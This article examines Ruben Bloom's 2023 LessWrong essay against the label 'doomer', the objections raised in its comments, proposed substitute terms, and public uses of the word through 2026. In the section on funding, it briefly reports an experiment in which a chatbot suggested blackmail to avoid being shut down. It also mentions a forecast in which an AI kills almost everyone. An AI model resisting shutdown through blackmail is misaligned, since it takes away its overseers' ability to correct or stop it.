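# "Some reasons to not say 'Doomer'": Ruben Bloom's post and the dispute over the label

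## What the post argues

Ruben Bloom published the short essay "Some reasons to not say 'Doomer'" on 9 July 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. A "doomer", in Bloom's sense, is someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. Bloom claims that the word does more harm than good because it generally makes people think less clearly. He gives three reasons: the word turns a belief into an identity, outsiders apply it, often unkindly, and different people mean different things by it.

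Bloom wrote as an insider. According to LessWrong's staff page, Bloom, who posts as "Ruby", joined the team in 2019 after studying electrical engineering and philosophy and working as a data scientist and product manager. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leading figures think that AI will very probably cause human extinction on the present course. LessWrong became a hub of the "rationalist" community, people who study the biases of human judgement and try to correct for them. It also hosted much of the early argument about existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. People in these circles often sum up their view as p(doom), the probability they give to such a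 catastrophe. The shorthand probably began in a 2009 LessWrong comment, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The debate in mid-2023

By the time Bloom wrote, the worry had spread far beyond such forums. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center released the statement partly to make the subject easier to raise. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it acknowledged that people can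 find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for much faster development of AI. Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, described it as an attack on "doomers", whose fears Andreessen dismissed as an irrational moral panic. So the word was already part of the fight over whether to restrain AI when Bloom, a month later, asked people to think twice about using it.

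### From a belief to an identity

Bloom's leading argument comes from the essayist and investor Paul Graham. In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), Graham asks why online discussions of religion and politics go badly, while discussions of Javascript or baking mostly do not. One possible explanation is that people feel no need for expertise before joining in. Graham rejects another, that the questions have no definite answers and so bad opinions can't be refuted, because some political questions, such as the cost of a new policy, do have definite answers and people fight over them anyway. He concludes that people cannot argue fruitfully about something that has become part of their identity, because they are then partisans.

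Graham therefore attributes the trouble to the people in the discussion rather than the topic. People wouldn't quarrel about a Bronze Age battle today, because no one would know which side to be on. But programmers who identify with the language they use can argue furiously about the merits of programming languages. Graham advises letting as little as possible into one's identity, up to the point of not considering oneself "an x" at all. He qualifies the theory with "if it's right" and supports it with what he has seen on forums.

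Bloom argues that calling someone a "doomer" makes their prediction about AI look like an essential property of the person, or a commitment. Someone who has looked at the arguments and concluded that AI will probably end in disaster has made a prediction, which new evidence could change. Bloom calls treating such a belief as a fixed property of the person "reification". The label also creates an opposing group, "not-doomers", and Bloom had recently heard a further coinage, "foomer". Because people tend to believe what those around them believe, the more and the less pessimistic already form social clusters. Names make the clusters easy to point at, and a disagreement about a forecast can then become a rivalry between tribes.

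Bloom thinks this makes everyone stupider. People start discussing one another instead of the evidence, and a person is much easier to dismiss than an argument. Changing one's mind also becomes harder, since nobody likes to be the odd one out among friends who all call themselves doomers, or who all think poorly of doomers. Bloom admits to having contributed by sometimes reacting to an unexpected p(doom) with surprise that amounted to social pressure. Bloom was trying to do this less, because reasonable people can disagree a great deal given the existing evidence.

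These causal claims rest on reasoning and personal experience. Graham's theory also doesn't fully support Bloom's use of it. Graham warns about the labels you have "for yourself", but a label that comes from strangers need not become part of anyone's identity. To apply Graham's essay to the word "doomer", Bloom must also assume that camps form around a name even when one camp never chose it. That could well happen, since people who are mocked together have a reason to support each other, but it is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

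Bloom's confession can also be used against the post's argument. The pressure in that story came from a number that a friend or colleague did not expect to surprise anyone, and it could arise without anyone saying "doomer". If people in Bloom's circle already felt pushed to conform over p(doom), the label can at most add to that pressure, and it would take surveys and experiments to find out how much.

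### A name from outside

Bloom's next complaint is that the word is impolite. He allows that it may have begun without malice, but argues that it now recalls "boomer" and the retort "OK boomer", which became hugely popular in late 2019 among younger people dismissing their elders' opinions. He added screenshots of people using "doomer" dismissively on Twitter. The word was in use before anyone applied it to AI. By 2008 it was current on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which oil extraction would begin to fall, and some people there called themselves doomers. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan were drawing caricatures with names that ended in "-oomer", an ending taken from "boomer". One was the Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying.

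Bloom also had the impression that people who fit the description seldom call themselves doomers, and that the word mostly comes from others. But Bloom points out that people who share a belief have little need to name it among themselves, so their silence does not prove that they dislike the name. Neither impression is based on a count. The screenshots show that some people use the word to mock, which is all the rest of the argument requires, but they do not show how common the mockery was. Bloom acknowledges that not everyone who says "doomer" means harm by it, and understands why people on Twitter, where space is limited, would want something shorter than "person with high P(Doom) who is worried about AI".

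Bloom concludes from these observations that courtesy calls for caution about giving people a name they did not choose and mostly have not adopted, which would be seen as hostile in many other areas of life. Bloom also argues that people should avoid a word that some use as an insult, even if they don't intend it as one themselves. These are norms, so no experiment could refute them, but how they apply depends on facts. If most of the people concerned came to call themselves doomers cheerfully, there would be much less reason to avoid the word. Bloom adds a practical consideration, that people who feel ridiculed will not contribute to a healthy discussion. This is an empirical claim, which the essay supports only with common sense.

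Bloom could be expected to like the rule, since he called doom "really likely" in a later post, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. That doesn't count against the rule, because people who are given a label are well placed to notice how others use it.

Groups sometimes make a hostile label less insulting by adopting it as their own name, which is known as reappropriation. Bloom's example is "Rats", short for rationalists, which some people may have meant nastily at first but which now carries little ill will. The same could happen to "doomer". Bloom would still object, because even a friendly name that sorts people by what they predict about AI is a name for an identity. Graham's essay suggests a stronger objection, since a group that adopts the word turns an outsiders' label into one its members apply to themselves, which is what he warns against.

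Bloom is "relatively more okay" with identifying as a "rationalist", arguing that being one is a clear group membership that does not change lightly, while a prediction about AI ought to be easy to change. Graham makes a similar exception in a note to his essay. He thinks it may be worth considering oneself a scientist, because the word is a placeholder that commits nobody to a particular belief, only to following the evidence.

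Graham and Bloom make similar exceptions for some labels, but on different grounds. Graham accepts a label that carries no doctrine, while Bloom accepts one whose membership is clear and stable. Stability alone does not make a label harmless, because churches also have clear and stable members, and religion is Graham's main example of an identity that ruins discussion. "Rationalist" fares better under Graham's test, as long as rationalists share a method and not a set of conclusions. A shared view of AI would bring the label closer to the kind Bloom wants to avoid.

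### Three meanings at a party

Bloom began the essay under the impression that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above 80% or so. Asking a few people at a party produced three definitions:

- someone whose p(doom) is about 80% or higher;
- someone who is generally worried about AI and thinks the problem deserves attention, even with a p(doom) as low as 5%;
- someone in the particular cluster of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger.

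One of the definitions sets a threshold on a probability, another describes an attitude, and the last refers to a social and intellectual group. Yudkowsky, who has put his p(doom) above 95%, is a doomer by any of them. Bengio, who put his at about 20% in the same month as Bloom's post, is a doomer if the word means a worried person, but not if it means someone at 80% or more. The looser meaning covers practically everyone who sincerely signed the extinction statement, including the chief executives whose companies were building the most advanced systems. Journalists could stretch the word further. Gordon counts, among the "doomer" myths that Andreessen attacked, the idea that AI could harm society through hate speech and misinformation, which has nothing to do with extinction.

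Even the numerical definition is inexact, because people disagree about what counts as doom. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two probabilities that could each be called his p(doom): about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that humans would go extinct as a result of building it.

The party poll is anecdotal. Bloom does not report how many people answered or how many chose each meaning, and the guests at one party are not a representative sample of the people who use the word. The poll is still good evidence that the word is ambiguous, because showing this requires only a few people who use it in different senses, and Bloom found them without much effort. The poll cannot show which sense is the usual one, or whether listeners can normally tell from the context.

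The ambiguity makes it harder to think clearly because people can mistake a rebuttal of one view for a rebuttal of another. Showing that an estimate of 95% is far too high gives no reason to think that 5% is too high. If people who hold either estimate are called "doomers", an audience may easily conclude that the doomers have lost the argument.

### What to say instead

Bloom would rather have speakers state what they mean. They could refer to "people who assign 80+% to Doom", for example, or say that they mean anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously. Bloom suggests that the extra length may be an advantage, because it acts as "a tax on talking about people" when it would be better to talk about ideas, arguments and evidence. Bloom's reasoning is that people will generalise about a group less if doing so takes more effort, and will turn to the arguments instead. Bloom does not test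 this, and a speaker who finds the long phrase tiresome might just as easily invent another short one.

Bloom also proposes two short terms for people who need one. An "AI pessimist" would be someone who expects AI to turn out badly, while "AI concerned" would describe anyone who finds the possible harm serious enough to deserve attention. These terms separate two of the meanings of "doomer" from membership in a group, and they drop the echo of "boomer". Neither term names the researchers around MIRI as a group, though a commenter soon proposed a name for them. The terms also don't resolve Bloom's objection about identity, since people can be as tribal about being pessimists as about being doomers. Only the full descriptions meet all of Bloom's complaints, but they are least practical on Twitter, where Bloom had found the mockery. People who want to mock have no reason to use longer wording,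 so the advice can at best persuade those who picked up the word without malice.

Bloom's stated aim was more to explain some reasons than to persuade anyone to act on them. Before hearing feedback, Bloom was not confident enough to tell everybody to replace one word with another, and thought the essay might have missed some side effects. Bloom asked readers for pushback and received it in a thread of 18 comments.

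## Objections in the comment thread and the search for another name

One commenter thought Bloom was blaming a word for the effects of social media. The commenter argued that people become tribal because sites like Twitter have them share posts with followers, so dropping "doomer" would make almost no difference. In the commenter's view, the only remedy was to accept that Twitter erodes its users' sanity and to avoid becoming a target there.

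The commenter gave no evidence that the difference would be negligible. Even if social media causes most of the tribalism, a mocking name could still add to it. Graham described the same sort of quarrel on web forums in February 2009, before Twitter had a retweet button. The objection is more persuasive as a claim that the tribalism came before the label. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an online debate that had begun to turn tribal. People who already dislike each other look for insults, and they can replace one that goes out of fashion. But this affects only Bloom's argument about tribes, since a word can be rude and ambiguous even where there are no tribes.

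### Who the post was for

Another commenter asked why Bloom was posting on LessWrong rather than arguing on Twitter, where the screenshots came from. The commenter expected that the people who used the word would probably just shrug and answer, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers", but could recall only one case of anyone calling them that, a meme that had angered Alexandros Marinos, a Twitter user, and could not find it again.

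That is weak evidence that "AI risk denier" was common, but people were looking for names for the other side. In another LessWrong discussion after the extinction statement, users suggested "deniers", "maniacs" and "Mary Sues". One participant objected that "denier" gets its force from climate science, where the evidence is far more extensive. Bloom's rule of courtesy would also count against all these names.

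Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered the question about the audience. He said that people at Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley for AI safety researchers, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such research, used "doomer" quite commonly, often to refer to a real cluster of views and without meaning it as an insult. The commenter had not known that anyone said it offline. Bloom then explained that he had written the post for these people, who were in his rough social circle, had picked up the word as it spread, and still wanted a productive discussion. He had included the screenshots only to show that others used the word with hostility.

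*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the word this way. Its author warns that research on controlling superhuman AI is badly off track, but thinks the problem is solvable and denies being an "Eliezer-style doomer". The author uses the word to mark a disagreement with Yudkowsky, without mockery.

Habryka's reply justifies posting on LessWrong, but it also weakens one of Bloom's reasons, because the word looks less like an outsiders' insult the more often insiders use it neutrally. Bloom then has to rely more on the complaints about identity and ambiguity, which apply to colleagues too. People who discuss AI risk every day have good reason to be exact about one another's beliefs.

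### A slur or a description

A third commenter was much harsher about the word than Bloom. This commenter wrote that almost every label for a group is too crude for a useful discussion, but that "doomer" isn't meant for discussion and instead shrinks a whole argument to a tiny meme so that people can ignore it. The commenter recommended recognising the word as a slur and treating anyone who uses it as unserious.

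Bloom only partly agreed. He replied that some people do want a word that lets them summarise and ignore, but others want to describe something, and he was asking them to reconsider. He also denied that all group labels are alike. Besides "rationalist", he cited "effective altruist", a name for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. People chose both names for themselves, and both stand for broad ideologies, whereas "doomer" refers to a single forecast in the middle of a political fight.

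Bloom makes the stronger case in this exchange. Many of the people Habryka described worked on the argument, so they were hardly trying to ignore it. A listener who decides from one word that a speaker has no interest in the details is dismissing the speaker instead of answering the argument, which was Bloom's complaint.

### Critics need a name too

The most damaging objection came from a commenter who was critical of the movement. The commenter argued that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political programme, so others would talk about it and would need a name for it. Its members used to call themselves the "AI safety community" or the "AI alignment community". According to the commenter, Yudkowsky had recently led a campaign to replace those terms with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people took up and which Bloom's post didn't mention. Critics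 would now be told that "AI safety" meant other people with another programme, and that "doomer" was rude. The commenter preferred a rude term to an inaccurate one, but promised to switch if the movement's members agreed on a name and used it themselves.

The sum was plausible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, through nonprofits and grants, to persuade elite institutions to worry about existential risk from AI. The spending also created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. More recently, campaigners have courted the wider public. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Critics of a campaign that size need some way to refer to it.

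The commenter backed the demand for a name by quoting a rule from Alicorn's *Expressive Vocabulary* (2018), another LessWrong essay: "Thou shalt not strike terms from others' expressive vocabulary without suitable replacement." Alicorn was criticizing pedantry. If a friend avoids a dip because it is "full of chemicals", replying that everything is made of chemicals doesn't help. The friend's meaning is clear, and English has no better word for it. "Toxins" may leave out a food colouring that the friend wants to avoid, while "additives" includes sugar. Alicorn's objection is that people who pretend not to understand take away a word without offering another.

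Alicorn argues that a "suitable replacement" must be at least as good as the old word in every respect, in the judgment of the person who would use it. That person may reject the new word because it means something slightly different, sounds ugly, has one more syllable, or gives them a vague feeling that somebody is trying to control them. Alicorn applies this standard even to "gypsy" and "Eskimo".

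Yet the maxim forbids less than the commenter implied. Alicorn says people mustn't pretend not to understand a word, but explicitly allows them to offer better ones and to avoid anyone whose vocabulary they can't stand. Bloom understood "doomer", explained what was wrong with it and suggested other wording, all of which Alicorn permits. The commenter also complained that vague gestures at alternatives weren't enough, but Bloom had named two, and the commenter conceded that "AI pessimist" was not a terrible candidate.

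The maxim is also a poor guide to whether someone ought to keep using a word. Because the speaker is the only judge, a person who enjoys the mockery can reject every polite substitute because it doesn't mock. Alicorn accepts this, and would not correct people who insist on a word because they see the thing "in some horrid way". The maxim ignores how the word affects the people it names. That may be reasonable for chemicals in a dip, but people have feelings about what they are called.

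In a later addition, Alicorn defends vague words. Listeners understand "the music is loud" without a figure in decibels because they know which end of the scale "loud" refers to. The same defence would apply to "doomer" if it only meant someone more worried about AI than most. But the definitions Bloom heard at the party range from a probability to a social circle, so they differ in more than degree. A listener may have no idea whether a speaker is criticising a forecast or a group of colleagues.

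### What the movement has called itself

The history of the term "AI safety" suggests why an accurate and polite name is hard to find. The AI researcher David Krueger, a founding research director of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, tells this history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. Researchers worried about existential risk adopted the term around 2015. Krueger thinks they did so to make the worry respectable, by grouping it with ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but it also diluted the term, so people popularised "AI existential safety" to refer to the original worry. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, used "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety".

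"AI alignment" came into use at about the same time as "AI safety". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that the term was invented to pick out the hard technical problem of building an AI system that shares a person's goals closely enough for the person to delegate to it safely. By 2021 "alignment" was the more popular name, but it too then became diluted as companies applied it to training chatbots to follow instructions. The post *Branding* argues for "AGI safety" instead, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Engineers, politicians and military leaders nod when they hear "safety", the post argues, but people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means.

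"AI notkilleveryoneism" was an attempt at a name that nobody could dilute. The commenters disagreed about who had taken over the term "AI safety". One quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that it now meant fundable, "relatable" topics and "academic-left handwringing", and guessed that he meant Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias and other present harms of AI. Another replied that Yudkowsky was wrong, because people usually call that work AI ethics. If so, the critic could have said "AI safety" with little risk of confusion even in 2023.

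The older name, "AI safety", has since recovered. Krueger reports that it is again shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers other concerns. One researcher told Krueger of working on alignment but "not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger suspects that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Opponents also use the name. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who say that their company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world, and call them "the AI safety community". The Philadelphia Inquirer writes of "AI safety advocates". According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, many so-called doomers would be more likely to describe themselves that way.

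So critics now have a term that is both accurate and polite, at least for the organisations. But "AI safety" has drawbacks. It can also describe the work of an engineer who makes models more reliable and finds talk of extinction fanciful. Krueger also complains that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied the phrase to "wokeness" to dismiss the concerns behind it, which has led some people to switch to "AI security".

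The commenter's objection also treats a movement and a forecast as the same thing. A movement with donors, staff and a programme can choose a name, and its critics can fairly ask it to. People who merely expect AI to end badly have no organisation to choose one for them. When *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* criticised the movement as a whole, one reader disputed that there was a single movement. Bloom was writing about the forecast. Critics lose only brevity if they write "AI safety groups" when criticising the lobbying and "people who think extinction likely" when criticising the prediction.

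### Pessimists of several kinds

Bloom's own short substitute, "AI pessimist", fails because it is too broad, as a commenter noticed. Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are very pessimistic about AI, but they also harshly criticize the idea that it will wipe out humanity. A term that covers both them and Yudkowsky would be no clearer than "doomer", and might be worse.

*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* explains why a single scale from optimism to pessimism doesn't describe the debate. It divides the participants into Doomers, Boosters such as Andreessen, who want AI developed fast, and Realists such as Gebru, who think people exaggerate what AI can do. Doomers and Realists agree, against the Boosters, that too little regulation is more dangerous than too much, but they disagree about whether AGI will arrive within five years. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, for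 example, is by a self-described Skeptic who is alarmed about disinformation, faulty facial recognition and lost jobs, but who sees the doomers as a rival faction.

"Pessimist" also doesn't specify what the pessimism is about. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* points out that many people called AI doomers are optimistic about technological progress in general, but not about AI. Others are pessimistic about the state of research but hopeful that better research would succeed.

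Another commenter used "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs common around MIRI, and wondered about saying "MIRI-style pessimist" instead. The cluster includes a high p(doom), a belief in a fast takeoff (AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time), and a belief that advanced AI systems will be highly rational agents that pursue their goals consistently. "AI pessimist" would convey only the high p(doom).

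The distinction is useful because someone can have a high p(doom) without sharing the other views typical of MIRI. In 2023 Andrew Critch, a researcher who had once worked at MIRI, put his p(doom) at about 80%. He attributed about 20% to a single AI taking over in the way Yudkowsky fears, and about 50% to competition among many AI systems after their makers had learned to make each one obey. Critch is a doomer by the numerical definition but not a MIRI-style pessimist, and much of his worry would remain even if fast takeoff were refuted. "MIRI-style pessimist" is therefore the best short substitute for describing people who hold that cluster of views. It doesn't work for the much larger group outside the cluster, and it means nothing to someone who has never heard of MIRI.

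### Bensinger's scale

Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a new, more systematic set of labels. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the proposal and gave the lack of a consistent meaning as one drawback of "AI doomer". AISafety.info lists his terms for different levels of p(doom). People below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those between about 2% and 20% are "AGI-wary", those between about 20% and 80% are "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% are "AGI-grim".

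Three people who all want governments to treat the danger seriously might put the chance of doom at 5%, 25% and 90%. Whether they are doomers depends on the definition. Bloom began with a threshold of about 80%. *Varieties of Doom*, whose author used to give a figure of 12%, recalls and rejects a rule that anyone above 10% was a doomer because such a number already settles what to do about AI. The loosest definition includes anyone who is worried.

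| p(doom) | Odds of catastrophe | Bensinger's term | Doomer at about 80% or more? | Doomer above 10%? | Doomer if worried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | AGI-wary | No | No | Yes |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | AGI-alarmed | No | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | AGI-grim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a journalist calls all three doomers, readers will not learn that two of them think a catastrophe will probably not happen, or how far apart the three are. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by how much likelier that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 5% to 90% raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:1, which takes evidence 171 times likelier if catastrophe is coming. Moving from 25% to 90% takes a factor of 27, while moving from 5% to 25% takes only a little over 6. By this measure, the person at 25% is much closer to the wary person at 5% than to the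 grim one at 90%.

A person's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine which policy they favor. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could demand a halt because they find that intolerable, while someone at 25% could want to go ahead because of the benefits. Bensinger therefore has separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI, including "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists". AISafety.info notes that "doomer" tends to conflate the forecast with the policy. The word can also suggest fatalism, the belief that extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting. It is often used that way in arguments about climate change, but few people hold this belief about AI.

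The scale is clearly more informative than "doomer", but it has flaws. Bengio's 20% falls on the line between wary and alarmed. People at 25% and 75% share a label although they disagree about what will probably happen. The scale is also vague because p(doom) is vague. *Taboo P(doom)* observes that two people can give the same figure when one means that AI will kill everyone and the other means that humanity will slowly lose power while people go on living good lives. Depending on the meaning of "doom", Christiano's estimate is either 50%, which would put him well within the alarmed group, or 20%, which would put him at its edge.

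*Stop talking about p(doom)* reports that enthusiasts for faster AI development often dismiss such probabilities as made-up numbers, and people who reject the numbers are unlikely to accept labels based on them. The scale is also unlikely to meet Alicorn's standard, since speakers would have to memorise its boundaries and explain them to nearly everyone. It does address Bloom's worry about identity better than most names, because the label changes with the estimate. A person who moves from 25% to 15% on new evidence also moves from "alarmed" to "wary".

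### "AI prepper" and the names in use by 2026

Nevin Freeman also looked for a replacement for "doomer" and settled on "AI prepper". One LessWrong user thought it was not great, while another called it a definite improvement but slightly preferred "strategist".

"Prepper" already means someone who stores food and equips a shelter to survive a disaster, and by 2026 people were using it in that sense about AI. *Issue 001* of the newsletter The AI Prepper opens with posts by technology insiders that advise readers to learn to forage and stock up on supplies. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* describes "new preppers" in Silicon Valley and discusses how to judge an expert who warns of apocalypse and also sells a $39,000 bunker. Someone who fears human extinction wants to prevent it, because no bunker would help. The name therefore misrepresents that person's main aim, and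 preppers already attract plenty of ridicule.

According to AISafety.info, no alternative to "AI doomer" has gained traction. Journalists and opponents do use the polite term "AI safety", but it is older than Bloom's post. People still say "doomer", including some of those it describes. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger refers to an earlier "coming-out post" about no longer being an AI doomer. The phrase is partly a joke, but it presents a change of forecast as a change of identity, a way of thinking that Bloom had hoped to discourage.

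## How the word has been used in public debate

The commenters on Bloom's post argued mostly from their own impressions of how people used the word. It has since appeared in presidential politics, news headlines and a criminal case, so readers can now check three of Bloom's claims against documented uses. He claimed that the word is ambiguous, that it is often hostile, and that it draws attention away from arguments and towards people. The cases below are conspicuous ones, mostly from 2025 and 2026, so they can show that a use exists but not how common it is. A hostile post that contains "doomer" also doesn't show that the word made its author hostile.

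### One word for several forecasts

AISafety.info distinguishes three views that could get someone called an AI doomer:

- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to prevent it, as many AI researchers and the heads of AI companies believe;
- extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent, which is the view of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI;
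- extinction is inevitable, so there is no point in trying.

The fatalist sense is common in the climate debate but rare in the AI debate, so someone who knows the word from climate could think that a campaigner for AI regulation has given up, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. AISafety.info also lists some stray uses of the word, such as for the belief that AI will put artists out of work or even that it will never become very capable.

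The difference between "plausible" and "highly probable" affects whether the label fits Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a 2023 post, he explained why he was less of a doomer than some other people. He is the main target of a long essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with a subtitle about the difference between "AI safety and AI doom". Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and cites the 2023 post for the higher figure.

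On those figures, Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive. He is a doomer only in the sense that he finds extinction plausible enough to act on, as do many people who study AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A critic could fairly answer that a one-in-three chance of everybody dying is an extraordinary thing to believe, and Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. But then the dispute is about whether one in three is too high, and a reader who sees only the word "doom" won't know that.

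The label is also a poor guide to what Alexander wants done. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) points out that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban. Pinker's essay criticised Alexander for exaggerating the danger. Five days later, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised him for being too willing to let companies rush towards that danger. Alexander had argued against "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness), the idea that people at AI companies who think their employers reckless should quit at once and warn the public. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as an openly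 jingoistic race.

News organisations have tried to sort the participants into camps. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a guide from mid-September, contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. The headline names only two camps, which puts Amodei among the doomers with Yudkowsky, who wants the companies building the most advanced AI to stop. Amodei runs one of those companies and has promoted AI's benefits, so he fits the label only in its loosest sense.

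Euronews also translated the word inconsistently. Its French headline uses *alarmistes*, the German one keeps *Doomer*, and the Portuguese one uses *céticos* ("sceptics"), though in English-language arguments about AI, a sceptic is usually someone who doubts that the technology is so powerful.

AFP's guide of the same day, which eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026), adds "a cautious middle" to the two opposing camps. This third category helps describe people like Amodei, but not Gebru, whose position isn't halfway between fearing extinction and dismissing every danger. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) rejects the two-sided picture and describes a range of competing voices.

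### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Hostile uses are easy to find. In November 2023, four months after Bloom's post, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted a poster who told "Doomer people" that everybody was now ready to bounce them out of "polite sane person company". An account called "Beff Jezos — e/acc" replied that no one would ever trust effective altruists or doomers again. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement for developing technology as fast as possible.) Both posts treated doomers as a faction that had tried to seize a company and lost, and neither contained an argument about AI.

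David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has used the word both with and without an argument about AI itself. In August 2025, as Lichtenberg reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), he set out a view of AI in which humans remain in control and the fears are overblown. Events can prove that view right or wrong. Three months later he turned to who paid for the warnings, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires in the effective altruism movement.

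Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one". Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

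The polls don't show that the donors caused the distrust, since the two countries differ in many other ways. If their money had caused it, Americans ought to be worried about extinction in particular. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made much the same point to Roytburg and added that the support of some wealthy people for a view "isn't an argument against it".

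The critics are nevertheless right that funding and rhetoric deserve scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, has paid for 30 projects that produce videos and posts about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its content creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. Viewers have good reason to want to know who pays for such videos and how their makers choose the words, because the answers help them judge how far to trust a messenger and how spontaneous a wave of concern is. But the phrase "Doomer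 Industrial Complex" conflates these questions with the separate question of whether AI could cause extinction.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI and threatened murder. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then complained that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences".

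*OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports Lehane's remarks more fully. Lehane described two extremes. One promises that everyone will live by the beach and paint in watercolours, and the other, "which I would call the doomers", has "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". So Lehane was mocking the utopians too, and did argue for doubting both groups on the grounds that extreme predictions had not come true. But the description of doomers is poor. People who fear that AI will kill everyone have a dark view of what AI might do, and most of them are trying to keep humanity alive.

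According to NonZero Newsletter, Weiss-Blatt read the accused man's Discord posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long process of radicalisation. Further evidence about him could support or undermine this causal claim. If it is right, people who warn of extinction have a reason to choose their words carefully, even if their forecast is correct.

Others blamed the whole group for what one man was accused of doing. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) said that "the AI doomers" had "begun visiting violence upon the offices of California tech companies". The word makes this generalization easy. If "doomer" can mean anyone who takes extinction seriously, the accusation covers Bengio and Hinton as well as the man who allegedly threw the bottle. A Fortune headline was more restrained. It appeared on Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused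 of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) and called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Given the manifesto, that is accurate on most definitions, though some readers will have first met the word there.

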